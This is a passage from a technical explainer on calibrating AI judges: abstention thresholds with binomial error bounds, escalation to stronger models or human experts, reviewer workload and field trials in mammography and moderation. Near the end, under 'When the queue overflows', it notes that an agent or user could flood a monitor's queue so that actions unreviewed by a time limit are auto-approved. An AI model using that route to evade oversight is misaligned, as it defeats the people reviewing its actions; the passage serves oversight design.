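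5. Start at the strictest threshold and work downward. Stop at the first one whose bound exceeds α, and use the one before it. If the first threshold already fails, abstain on everything.

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent verdicts, each with probability R of being wrong. The bound is exact because it comes directly from the binomial distribution rather than from an approximation that becomes unreliable when errors are few.

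Suppose that a calibration set of 500 cases gives these counts, which are invented:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 280 | 20 | 7.1% | 9.5% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 330 | 29 | 8.8% | 11.1% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.80 | 370 | 36 | 9.7% | 12.0% | Not reached |

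At a confidence threshold of 0.90, the judge got 20 of 280 accepted verdicts wrong. A judge with a true error rate of 10% would do that well only about 6% of the time, which is below the permitted 10% chance, so the threshold passes. At 0.85, the observed error rate of 8.8% is still below the 10% target, but a judge with a true error rate of 10% would do that well about a quarter of the time, so the evidence is too weak. The method therefore keeps 0.90, which covers 56% of the cases. Using the lowest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target would have given 0.80.

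The order of testing matters because each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that should fail. If the developer tested a hundred thresholds and kept the best, a bad one could easily pass by luck. Working downward and stopping at the first failure avoids this problem. The method can choose a bad threshold only if the first one it reaches with a true error rate above the target passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, however many thresholds come after it. Statisticians developed this method, called fixed sequence testing, for clinical trials.

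The bound also sets a minimum amount of evidence. With α and δ at 10%, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted cases to pass, even if the judge made no mistakes, so there is no point starting with one that accepts only five. For a target error rate of 1%, the minimum is 230 error-free cases. Calibration sets have to grow as the tolerable error rate shrinks, so a small local sample, like the one *JEV-as-a-Judge* used to set its thresholds, can support only a loose target.

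### The summarisation experiment

Jung and colleagues' main test used TL;DR, a collection of online posts, each with two summaries and several people's opinions on which is better. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all from 2024 or earlier. Each case started with the cheapest judge and moved to the next if that judge's confidence, estimated using simulated annotators, was below its threshold. The target was 90% agreement with the majority of people, with a permitted failure probability of 10%. The researchers set a threshold for each judge, allowing each a third of that probability. They used 500 calibration cases and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits.

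| Method | TL;DR, target 90%: coverage | TL;DR: splits that met the target | ChatArena, target 85%: coverage | ChatArena: splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no threshold | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold at the target accuracy | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target in calibration | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
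| Three judges, thresholds from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The method met the target in 90.8% of splits, above the required 90%. Its coverage was only slightly lower than that of the lowest-threshold rule, but the last row also uses different judges, so the two differ in more than the margin for bad luck.

The table's TL;DR result for GPT-4-turbo looks wrong. The model agreed with people on at most 79% of the TL;DR comparisons in the same paper. Even if all of the 10.4% of verdicts it withheld were wrong, the rest would be only 88% right, so it is hard to see how it could have reached 90% in 42.0% of splits. The ChatArena result, where the same rule almost never worked, is better evidence against setting the threshold at the target accuracy.

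Jung and colleagues also checked whether the judges were abstaining for sensible reasons. They collected several human opinions on each ChatArena case and found that 90% of people agreed with the majority on cases the judges accepted, and 82% on cases they declined. The accepted and declined cases didn't differ significantly in how much the two answers overlapped or differed in length. The judges were therefore declining cases that people also found debatable, although 82% agreement suggests that many of these cases still had a clear favourite.

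Today's judges would probably cover more than 55.7% of comparisons at the same target. The method doesn't depend on the model, because it only counts errors at each threshold, but it can't reduce the number of comparisons left over. With a million comparisons, 55.7% coverage leaves 443,000 without a verdict from any judge. If experts can review only 100,000 of these, the developer has to find a better judge or a better confidence measure, accept a higher error rate, or leave most of them unscored.

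### Controlling the average error rate

SCOPE, which Badshah and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses a simpler rule. Each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set earns a credit of α, each wrong one uses up 1 − α, and the total credit must be at least 1. With k wrong verdicts among n accepted, this reduces to

(k + 1) / n ≤ α

Under SCOPE, the developer adds one imaginary error and then picks the lowest threshold that meets the target. On the invented counts above, that threshold would be 0.80, because 37/370 is exactly 10%. It would cover 74% of cases, compared with 56% under the upper bound.

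SCOPE gets its extra coverage by offering a weaker guarantee. It aims to keep the error rate within the target on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues limit the chance that any one calibration leads to an error rate above the target. A guarantee on the average is less reassuring because a developer usually calibrates only once. SCOPE's proof is also weak where it assumes that a new case has the same expected loss at the chosen threshold as the calibration cases, because the rule selects that threshold for its low loss on those same calibration cases.

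The experiments still support the method. Badshah and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks, half of them for calibration, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. With the target error rate set at 10%, the average was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark. Coverage ranged from 24.6%, for a 7-billion-parameter judge on the MT-Bench conversations, to 98.3%, for a 32-billion-parameter judge on the easier RewardBench. Because the averages were so close to the target, the error rate probably exceeded it in many individual splits.

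For the same small judge on MT-Bench, SCOPE raised coverage to 24.6%, from 10.2% with a threshold that left out the imaginary error. The gain must come from SCOPE's better confidence measure, which runs the judge in both presentation orders, while the comparison method didn't. The imaginary error can't have raised coverage, because it only makes the threshold stricter.

Stricter targets greatly reduce the share of cases a judge covers. The largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, covered 95% of MT-Bench at a 20% target, 54% at a 10% target and 7% at a 5% target. These judges date from 2024, but the pattern should hold for any judge whose most confident verdicts contain some errors.

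### Looking for evidence before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026) applies the exact binomial bound to two thresholds at once, one for the judge's first verdict on an answer to a factual question and one for its second verdict, after a web search. The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four collections, judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and 100 random splits.

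With a 20% target and Qwen3-8B judging answers from another copy of itself, the search raised coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. The error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 18% on both.

Most of the gain comes from the wording of the second prompt, although the paper attributes it to the retrieved evidence. In a control on HotpotQA, using the second prompt with the space for evidence left empty raised coverage from 5% to 57%. Adding the evidence raised it by another 17 points. Asking the judge to check its own verdict, also without evidence, raised coverage to only 7%.

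The headline thresholds also lack the full guarantee. The developer searches all pairs of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage, which is the kind of search that gives luck many chances. The paper includes a corrected version that divides the permitted failure probability by the number of pairs:

| Qwen3-8B judging Qwen3-8B, 20% target | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
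| Coverage, uncorrected search | 100% | 100% | 74% | 82% |
| Coverage, full guarantee | 93% | 100% | 30% | 5% |

The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases and so aren't independent chances to pass by luck. A valid method could reach a coverage between the two rows. In the experiments, the average error rate stayed within the target even without the correction. But a developer who has promised a guarantee can only claim the coverage in the second row or test the pairs in an order fixed beforehand.

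The same paper shows that coverage rises with the number of labeled calibration cases. With the uncorrected search, coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% target was 55% with 200 cases, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500. More labels reduce the margin needed to guard against an unlucky calibration sample, so the threshold can be lower, but most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred.

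### What the guarantee promises

Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers only agreement with the reference labels. If the labels are people's majority opinion, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the majority will pass. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* used labels from another AI model, which compared each answer with a list of correct ones. When an answer had to match the list word for word to be labelled correct, the coverage of a 14-billion-parameter judge on NQ-Open at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero. The judge's verdicts were the same, but many now counted as errors because a correct answer had used different words. Anyone who reports such a guarantee should name the source of the labels, because its meaning depends on them.

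The target applies to the average over accepted cases, so verdicts near the threshold can have a higher error rate than the target. In the invented counts, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 added 80 verdicts, 10 of them wrong. Those 80 have an error rate of 12.5%, although the average at 0.90 is 7.1%. If an expert review costs a tenth as much as a wrong verdict, Chow's rule would send all 80 to the expert, while the 10% target would accept them. A target risk suits verdicts that feed into a total, such as a benchmark score, but costs are a better basis for the threshold when each decision matters on its own.

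The promise also extends only to cases like those in the calibration set, and it lapses if the cases or the judge change.

### Groups that abstention serves worse

An average over accepted cases can also hide a high error rate on one type of work. Suppose a judge accepts 800 ordinary answers and 100 mathematical proofs, and its verdicts are wrong on 40 of each. Its overall error rate is 8.9%, within a 10% target, but it is wrong on 40% of the proofs.

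Raising the threshold doesn't always help. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, classifiers had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

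Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it did not reliably raise accuracy for the worst-served group. On a set of celebrity photographs, this group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more, because the classifier was most confident where the misleading cue was strongest. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, the group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, which tested whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next worst group gained more, going from 77% to 95%.

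Training the classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention largely solved the problem, and abstaining then helped all groups. But this requires knowing the groups during training, and most developers who use an AI judge don't train it.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with three small language models answering multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups shifted between calibration and use, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each subject and level of difficulty reduced this to zero for two of the models on one benchmark, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark,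 the method in most cases abstained on every question. Grouping by difficulty was essential, because without it the error rate exceeded the limit in about 11% of trials, the same as with a single threshold.

Small groups are hard to certify. Testing five groups at once with an overall failure probability of 10% leaves 2% for each. With a target error rate of 10%, each group then needs 38 accepted cases without an error, up from 22 for a single test. A rare language or a narrow branch of mathematics may not have that many labelled examples, and the overseer has to abstain on the whole group until it does.

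Abstaining more often on a group protects it from wrong verdicts but gives it fewer verdicts overall. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism for small subgroups. If the fallback is to leave unjudged examples out of training, the model will learn least about the subjects on which it has the fewest examples. Developers should therefore measure both coverage and error for each group, and collect their next labels for the groups with the lowest coverage.

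## Escalating cases to a stronger judge or an expert

An abstention threshold leaves some cases without a verdict. The overseer can pass these cases to a second judge, if one is available, and treat that judge's verdict as final. The second judge may be a stronger AI model or a person, and either can be wrong.

### When a second judge helps

Suppose the first judge keeps a share φ of the cases and escalates the rest. Let a₁ be the first judge's accuracy and a₂ the second's, each measured on the group of cases named in brackets. The accuracy of the combination is

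accuracy = φ · a₁(kept) + (1 − φ) · a₂(escalated)

Subtracting either judge's accuracy on all the cases shows what the combination gains over that judge alone:

gain over the first judge = (1 − φ) · [ a₂(escalated) − a₁(escalated) ]

gain over the second judge = φ · [ a₁(kept) − a₂(kept) ]

Escalation is more accurate than the first judge alone only if the second judge is better on the escalated cases. The second judge's accuracy on other cases makes no difference, so a judge that is worse overall can still help. Outperforming the second judge alone is harder, because the first judge has to be better on the cases it keeps. If the two are equally accurate on those cases, escalation saves money but only matches the second judge's accuracy.

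A second judge can correct only the errors it doesn't share. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compares two judges on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, was wrong on 75 pairs, and GPT-6 Astra, a far more expensive reasoning model from OpenAI, was wrong on 24. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5 pairs, but both were wrong on 15. Replacing all of Jev's verdicts with GPT-6 Astra's would correct 60 errors and introduce 9. Even a router that always picked the right judge when there was one would leave the 15 shared errors.

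### Learning to defer

A threshold on the first judge's confidence doesn't reflect how accurate the second judge is on a particular case. Suppose an AI judge is 80% sure of its verdict on a contract clause and on a chemistry answer, and the available expert is right 95% of the time on such clauses but 70% of the time on such chemistry. The AI judge should escalate the clause and keep its own verdict on the chemistry answer, but a single threshold would escalate both or neither.

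Learning to defer is a way of training a system to make this comparison for each case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). If expert reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the system should defer on a case x when

P(expert right | x) > P(model right | x)

If each review has a price, this becomes the earlier cost rule for an imperfect expert, except that the expert's error rate varies by case.

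Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), showed how to train a classifier that follows the rule. They add "defer" to the list of labels the classifier can choose from and minimise

loss = −log q(y) − 1[m = y] · log q(defer)

Here q is the probability that the classifier gives to each option, y is the reference label and m is the expert's verdict. 1[m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training on a case therefore raises the probability of the correct label and, if the expert was right, the probability of deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the classifier gives the highest probability to the option that the rule recommends.

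The method needs a record of the expert's verdicts on cases with known answers, which few developers have. It also assumes that the expert's accuracy stays the same. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) criticise this assumption in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, because their human raters improved noticeably with practice. A developer without such a record can compare the two judges on a labelled sample from each type of work and escalate only the types on which the second judge does better.

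### A cheap judge backed by GPT-6

*JEV-as-a-Judge*, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a simple rule that escalates a case when the first judge, Jev, has low confidence. Jev costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 costs about $12. In the main test, Jev judged each pair of answers in both orders. Its pick stood if the pick's probability, averaged over the two orders, was at least 0.9. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's verdict. The researchers chose the threshold using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before looking at the results for the 1,610 test pairs.

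They then ran the whole procedure live on two new workloads, each with its own threshold. One was PPE, a set of questions in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The other was a part of JudgeBench with answers written by a Claude model.

| Test pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee, relative to GPT-6 alone |
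|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |
| New: PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| New: JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |
| New: both (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On the 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its fee. It escalated 31% of the pairs, which contained 85% of Jev's errors. On the new workloads, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the combination escalated 74% of pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly. The saving fell to a quarter of GPT-6's fee, as expected when the cheaper judge is weak.

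The saving is better established than the extra 0.9 points. The gain came entirely from RewardBench, where Jev must have been about 1.7 points more accurate than GPT-6 on the pairs it kept. But RewardBench's labels contain mistakes. A member of the research team re-examined the disputed items in a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Of the 29 pairs on which the judges disagreed, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5, and couldn't decide on the other 7. So in some cases where Jev seemed to beat GPT-6, the label may have been wrong.

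### Setting the threshold with about 100 labels

The guarantees discussed earlier limit the error rate of accepted verdicts. The Carnegie Mellon rule instead limits how much accuracy the developer gives up by not sending everything to the second judge. It requires about 100 labelled cases that both judges have judged. For each case i and each candidate threshold, let dᵢ be 1 if the combination is right and the second judge alone is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. A threshold passes if

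d̄ − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of the dᵢ, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of cases. The left side is an approximate 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy, so a threshold passes only if even a pessimistic estimate of the loss is within two percentage points. The developer uses the lowest threshold that passes and escalates everything if none does.

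On the 100 labelled PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost two points. That average loss is just within the limit, but s is about 0.14, so the lower bound is −0.02 − 0.023 = −0.043 and the threshold failed. A threshold of 0.95 lost nothing and passed.

Using the average without the margin is risky. In the main test, it gave a threshold of 0.7 for a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, the source of only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs. When the researchers redrew the labelled sample 2,000 times, this simpler rule led to a loss of more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws. Using the lower bound reduced that share to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to under 1%.

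The rule is unreliable when the labelled cases show no differences. Then s and the margin are both zero, although 100 cases are too few to rule out a two-point loss. Even if the combination lost 3% of cases in the long run, about one sample of 100 in twenty would contain no losses. An exact binomial bound would require 149 cases without a loss to rule out a two-point loss. A developer who needs a guarantee should use the exact calculation, but the quicker rule is good enough for controlling the cost of an evaluation.

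### Errors that both judges make

Escalation depends on the first judge being unsure when it is wrong, but an elaborately written wrong answer can make Jev confident. On pairs from RM-Bench, a test of how writing style affects judges, Jev was right 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style and 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Jev's confidence also became worse at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.76). If Jev escalated cases to GPT-6 whenever its confidence was below 0.9, the combination would be a percentage point less accurate than GPT-6 alone on the pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate. A threshold of 0.99 would close that gap but escalate 76% of those pairs.

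Escalating from Jev to GPT-5.4 would not have helped on long answers with no reference text to check against. Jev agreed with 53.5% of the human labels for whether an answer contained made-up content, and GPT-5.4 agreed with 56.0%. Both rates are close to chance, yet the models' average confidence was 0.91 and 0.96, respectively. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence could not be used to identify the wrong verdicts, and GPT-5.4 was not accurate enough to correct them.

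Rao and Callison-Burch found a more general problem, which is that second judges mostly repeated the first judge's most confident errors. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded human ratings, 84 in all, and looked at the verdicts of three cheap language models on the same items. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95%. With the cheap models as second judges, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers picked the threshold on the test data. But in the main runs, the cascades matched the best language model for under half its cost on seven of nine sets.

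*JEV-as-a-Judge* cites this result as a limit similar to its own, since neither team found that escalation repairs shared errors. The two studies differ in how many errors the judges share, probably because the tasks differ. JudgeBench answers are objectively right or wrong, and a reasoning model can often work out which. A rating from 1 to 5 depends on how people read the scale, and more computation doesn't correct a different reading. Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets. Some of the "errors" were also debatable, since people disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 that several of them had rated.

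The problem may grow as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Polling several models doesn't avoid this problem, since in the same experiments the median verdict of a panel of judges was never clearly better than the verdict of its most accurate member. Before relying on a second judge, a developer should use labelled escalated cases to count how many of the first judge's errors the second judge corrects and how many correct verdicts it overturns. If it corrects few errors, a different kind of check, such as running the code, looking up the source or asking a person, is more promising than a bigger model.

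### Passing doubtful facts to people

The Google DeepMind study shows that people can help even when they are less accurate overall than the AI. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the majority verdict.

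The AI judge was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual human raters, who were recruited online and had no special skill in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of about five or six raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7%.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed, with the AI right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. By the formula above, giving people these 280 sentences should raise overall accuracy by 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, and it did, from 87.7% to 89.3%. Human accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences, so people avoided many of the AI's errors there.

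When a later group of raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so both combined figures may be slightly too high. Some raters in the later group had done the task before, which may explain part of the second gain.

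### What to show the reviewer

The cleanest evidence on assistance comes from ten groups of raters who worked during the same few days. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. These are the average accuracies of individual raters on the 280 sentences for three of the groups, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What the raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
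|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in that row.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped them most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence without its reasoning also did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Neither warnings that the AI could be mistaken nor a bonus for accuracy prevented this.

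A likely explanation is that a rater who sees a verdict with reasons can check that the argument sounds plausible and agree, which is faster than weighing the sources. With search results and quotations, the rater still has to reach a conclusion. This evidence can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because software checked that each quotation came from the web page.

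Escalation makes over-reliance more harmful. The AI was wrong on about 12% of all the sentences but on almost 40% of the escalated ones, so the reviewer receives the cases where deferring to the AI is least safe. A team that tests an assistant on typical cases may therefore choose one that does harm on escalated cases.

Showing raters arguments for both sides prevented over-reliance but didn't make them right more often. Raters who saw AI arguments both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten groups, though not significantly below the unassisted group. The researchers suggest that people ignored the arguments because there was so much text. They also hadn't trained the model to argue for both answers.

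The benefit of assistance disappeared as the raters improved. In a third round, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, probably because practised raters could find the same evidence themselves. The AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. It could still mislead raters, but it gave them less useful information that they didn't already have. Handing the doubtful sentences to unassisted people still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. A team that gives reviewers an assistant should therefore keep some of them working without it and compare the two groups regularly.

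### When the reviewer can't judge either

Raters in the study could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, but they were asked to avoid both, and the analysis counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. This scoring is reasonable if every sentence needs a label, but it doesn't separate raters who said they were unsure from raters who chose an incorrect label.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 escalated cases, judges 90 of them, gets 72 right, and says they can't judge the other 10. The study would score the reviewer at 72% accuracy. In the terms used for AI judges, the reviewer has 90% coverage and a selective risk of 20%. If the reviewer guessed on the remaining 10 and got 5 right, the score would rise to 77%, but the overseer would gain only ten verdicts no better than coin flips.

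The published accuracies therefore understate how often raters were right when they gave a verdict. Because of this scoring, the study also didn't test whether people know when to abstain. An expert is often the last judge in the chain, and if they have to answer when unsure, they make the guess that the AI judge avoided, but with an expert's authority. Escalated cases need an option to abstain without penalty, a record of how often reviewers use it, and a fallback for the cases they abstain on.

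### Routing by risk in breast screening

The largest field trial of AI routing comes from Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system routed each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

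Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though the difference could be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports a 44.2% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

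The Swedish AI system routed mammograms by risk, which is how likely cancer is, rather than by confidence, which is how likely a verdict is to be right. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that it scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. If r is the probability of cancer and both kinds of error count equally, the confidence of the better verdict is the larger of r and 1 − r. When cancer is rare, the two rules mostly agree, since an increase in risk from 1% to 10% also reduces confidence in "no cancer" from 99% to 90%. They differ when a mammogram clearly shows cancer. A confidence rule wouldn't escalate a mammogram with a 95% risk, but the Swedish system would send it to two radiologists because missing a cancer is so harmful.

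The trial is strong evidence that an AI score can direct expert attention well. It is weaker evidence about abstention, because the AI never gave a final verdict and a radiologist read every mammogram. It also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the routing and how much from the AI's help in spotting suspicious areas.

A German system comes closer to routing by confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unclassified. If a radiologist read a highly suspicious examination as normal, the system showed an alert. Radiologists who used the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for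 further tests. They chose when to use it, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one, although the researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups.

Radiologists still read the examinations that the AI confidently tagged as normal, so their findings show what relying on those tags would have missed. Among women screened with the system, radiologists found 1,679 cancers, including 204 after accepting an alert and 20 in the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. Accepting every "normal" tag without a reading would have missed about 1% of the cancers found and removed nearly 60% of the examinations from the radiologists' workload.

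### Escalation in content moderation

Platforms that moderate content must continually decide which AI verdicts a person should check. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a moderating model is wrong. Its inputs were the moderator's token probabilities and stated confidence, along with two warnings the moderator could give in place of a verdict. One warning meant that the evidence was inconclusive, and the other that the policy didn't settle the case.

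The tests covered nine moderating models on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven of the nine on 1,680 English texts. A human review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error. At that price, escalating the wrong cases quickly becomes worse than escalating none. With GPT-4o-mini on the texts, never escalating cost $127. Escalating by the best single confidence measure led to 331 reviews and cost $132, while using the trained predictor led to 148 reviews and cost $38.

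The predictor lowered the cost for all seven models on the texts. On the videos, it helped some models considerably, cutting the cost for GPT-4o-mini from $37 to $22, for example, but for two Qwen models and a Llama model the cost was no lower than with the best simple measure. These are calculations on labelled datasets, not results from a working platform, and they assume that human reviewers are always right and that reviews always cost the same.

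The two warnings can also help a platform decide where to send a case. A senior reviewer may be able to settle a video with an unclear soundtrack. If the policy doesn't cover the case, a reviewer can only guess what the people who wrote the policy would want, so the case should go to them. Lail points out that the warnings are only the model's own reports. Before using them for routing, a platform should check on a labelled sample that the warnings identify the right cases.

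### How many reviewers it takes

Every escalation rate implies a workload. If N is the number of cases a day, φ the coverage, k the number of opinions on each escalated case and v the number of reviews a person completes in an hour, then

reviewer-hours per day = N · (1 − φ) · k / v

The raters in the Google DeepMind study completed about 14 reviews an hour on the sentences where the AI was less confident, compared with about 25 in the first round, when they worked on all the sentences without assistance. Part of the difference is the time spent reading the AI's output. But escalated cases also tend to be harder, so a team that plans with its average reviewing speed will probably underestimate the work.

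If a system handled 10,000 cases a day and escalated 31% of them, the rate in the main Jev test, people would have to review 3,100 cases a day. At 14 cases an hour, that takes about 220 hours, or 37 people reviewing for six hours a day each. This estimate assumes one reviewer per case, but the fact-checking results relied on a majority vote, with about 5.5 opinions per sentence in the first round.

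| Share escalated | Hours per day, one opinion | Hours per day, 5.5 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Jev on RewardBench) | 179 | 982 |
| 31% (Jev on both main benchmarks) | 221 | 1,218 |
| 74% (Jev on the new workloads) | 529 | 2,907 |

The escalation rate depends heavily on the kind of case. A team that hired enough people for a 31% escalation rate would need more than twice as many if it then received cases like those in the new workloads.

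Having a stronger AI judge review the escalated cases first leaves fewer for people. If GPT-6 judged the 3,100 cases and passed on the tenth it was least sure about, people would have 310 to review, or 22 hours of work. This works only if GPT-6 tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The 3,100 cases are harder than average, so the developer has to measure GPT-6's accuracy and AUROC on them rather than on all cases.

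### When the queue overflows

Suppose the team has 200 reviewer-hours a day but needs 221 to review every escalated case. It can review 2,800 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 9,000 after a month, which is more than three days' work.

A little spare capacity isn't enough either. With 225 hours, the team can review 3,150 cases a day, 50 more than usually arrive. If the judge escalates 35% of cases on a single day, 350 are left over and take a week to clear.

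If an organisation hasn't decided what to do with escalated cases that reviewers can't get to, the outcome will depend on how its reviewers and software happen to behave. Reviewers may hurry, which makes their verdicts less accurate without leaving any sign in the record. If a monitor's software approves actions automatically after a time limit, an agent or user can fill the queue with doubtful actions so that those not reviewed in time are approved.

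The fallbacks described earlier, such as leaving an example out of training or holding an action, also work for cases that reviewers don't reach. An operator can also slow down the system that produces the cases until the reviewers catch up. Where neither is possible, lowering the threshold shortens the queue by accepting more of the first judge's verdicts. This raises the error rate, and any guarantee calculated for the old threshold no longer applies. The developer should choose the lower threshold and know its error rate before a backlog occurs.

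Reviewers should also take cases in order of how much harm a review is likely to prevent, not in order of arrival. The expected benefit of reviewing a case is (1 − p − e) · L, where p is the first judge's confidence, e is the reviewer's chance of error and L is the harm from a wrong verdict. Dividing this by the expected reviewing time gives the benefit per minute. For example, if reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, reviewing a payment with a potential loss of 1,000 and a first-judge confidence of 0.90 has an expected benefit of 50. Reviewing a comment with a potential loss of 10 and a confidence of 0.55 has an expected benefit of 4. Ordering the queue by lowest confidence would still put the comment first.

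## Cases in which the overseer is confidently wrong

A confident error passes the confidence threshold for escalation, so no stronger judge or expert reviews it. Experts label only escalated cases, so the error is also missing from the labels that a team collects as it works. The team can correct hundreds of doubtful verdicts a week without learning anything about the errors among the confident ones.

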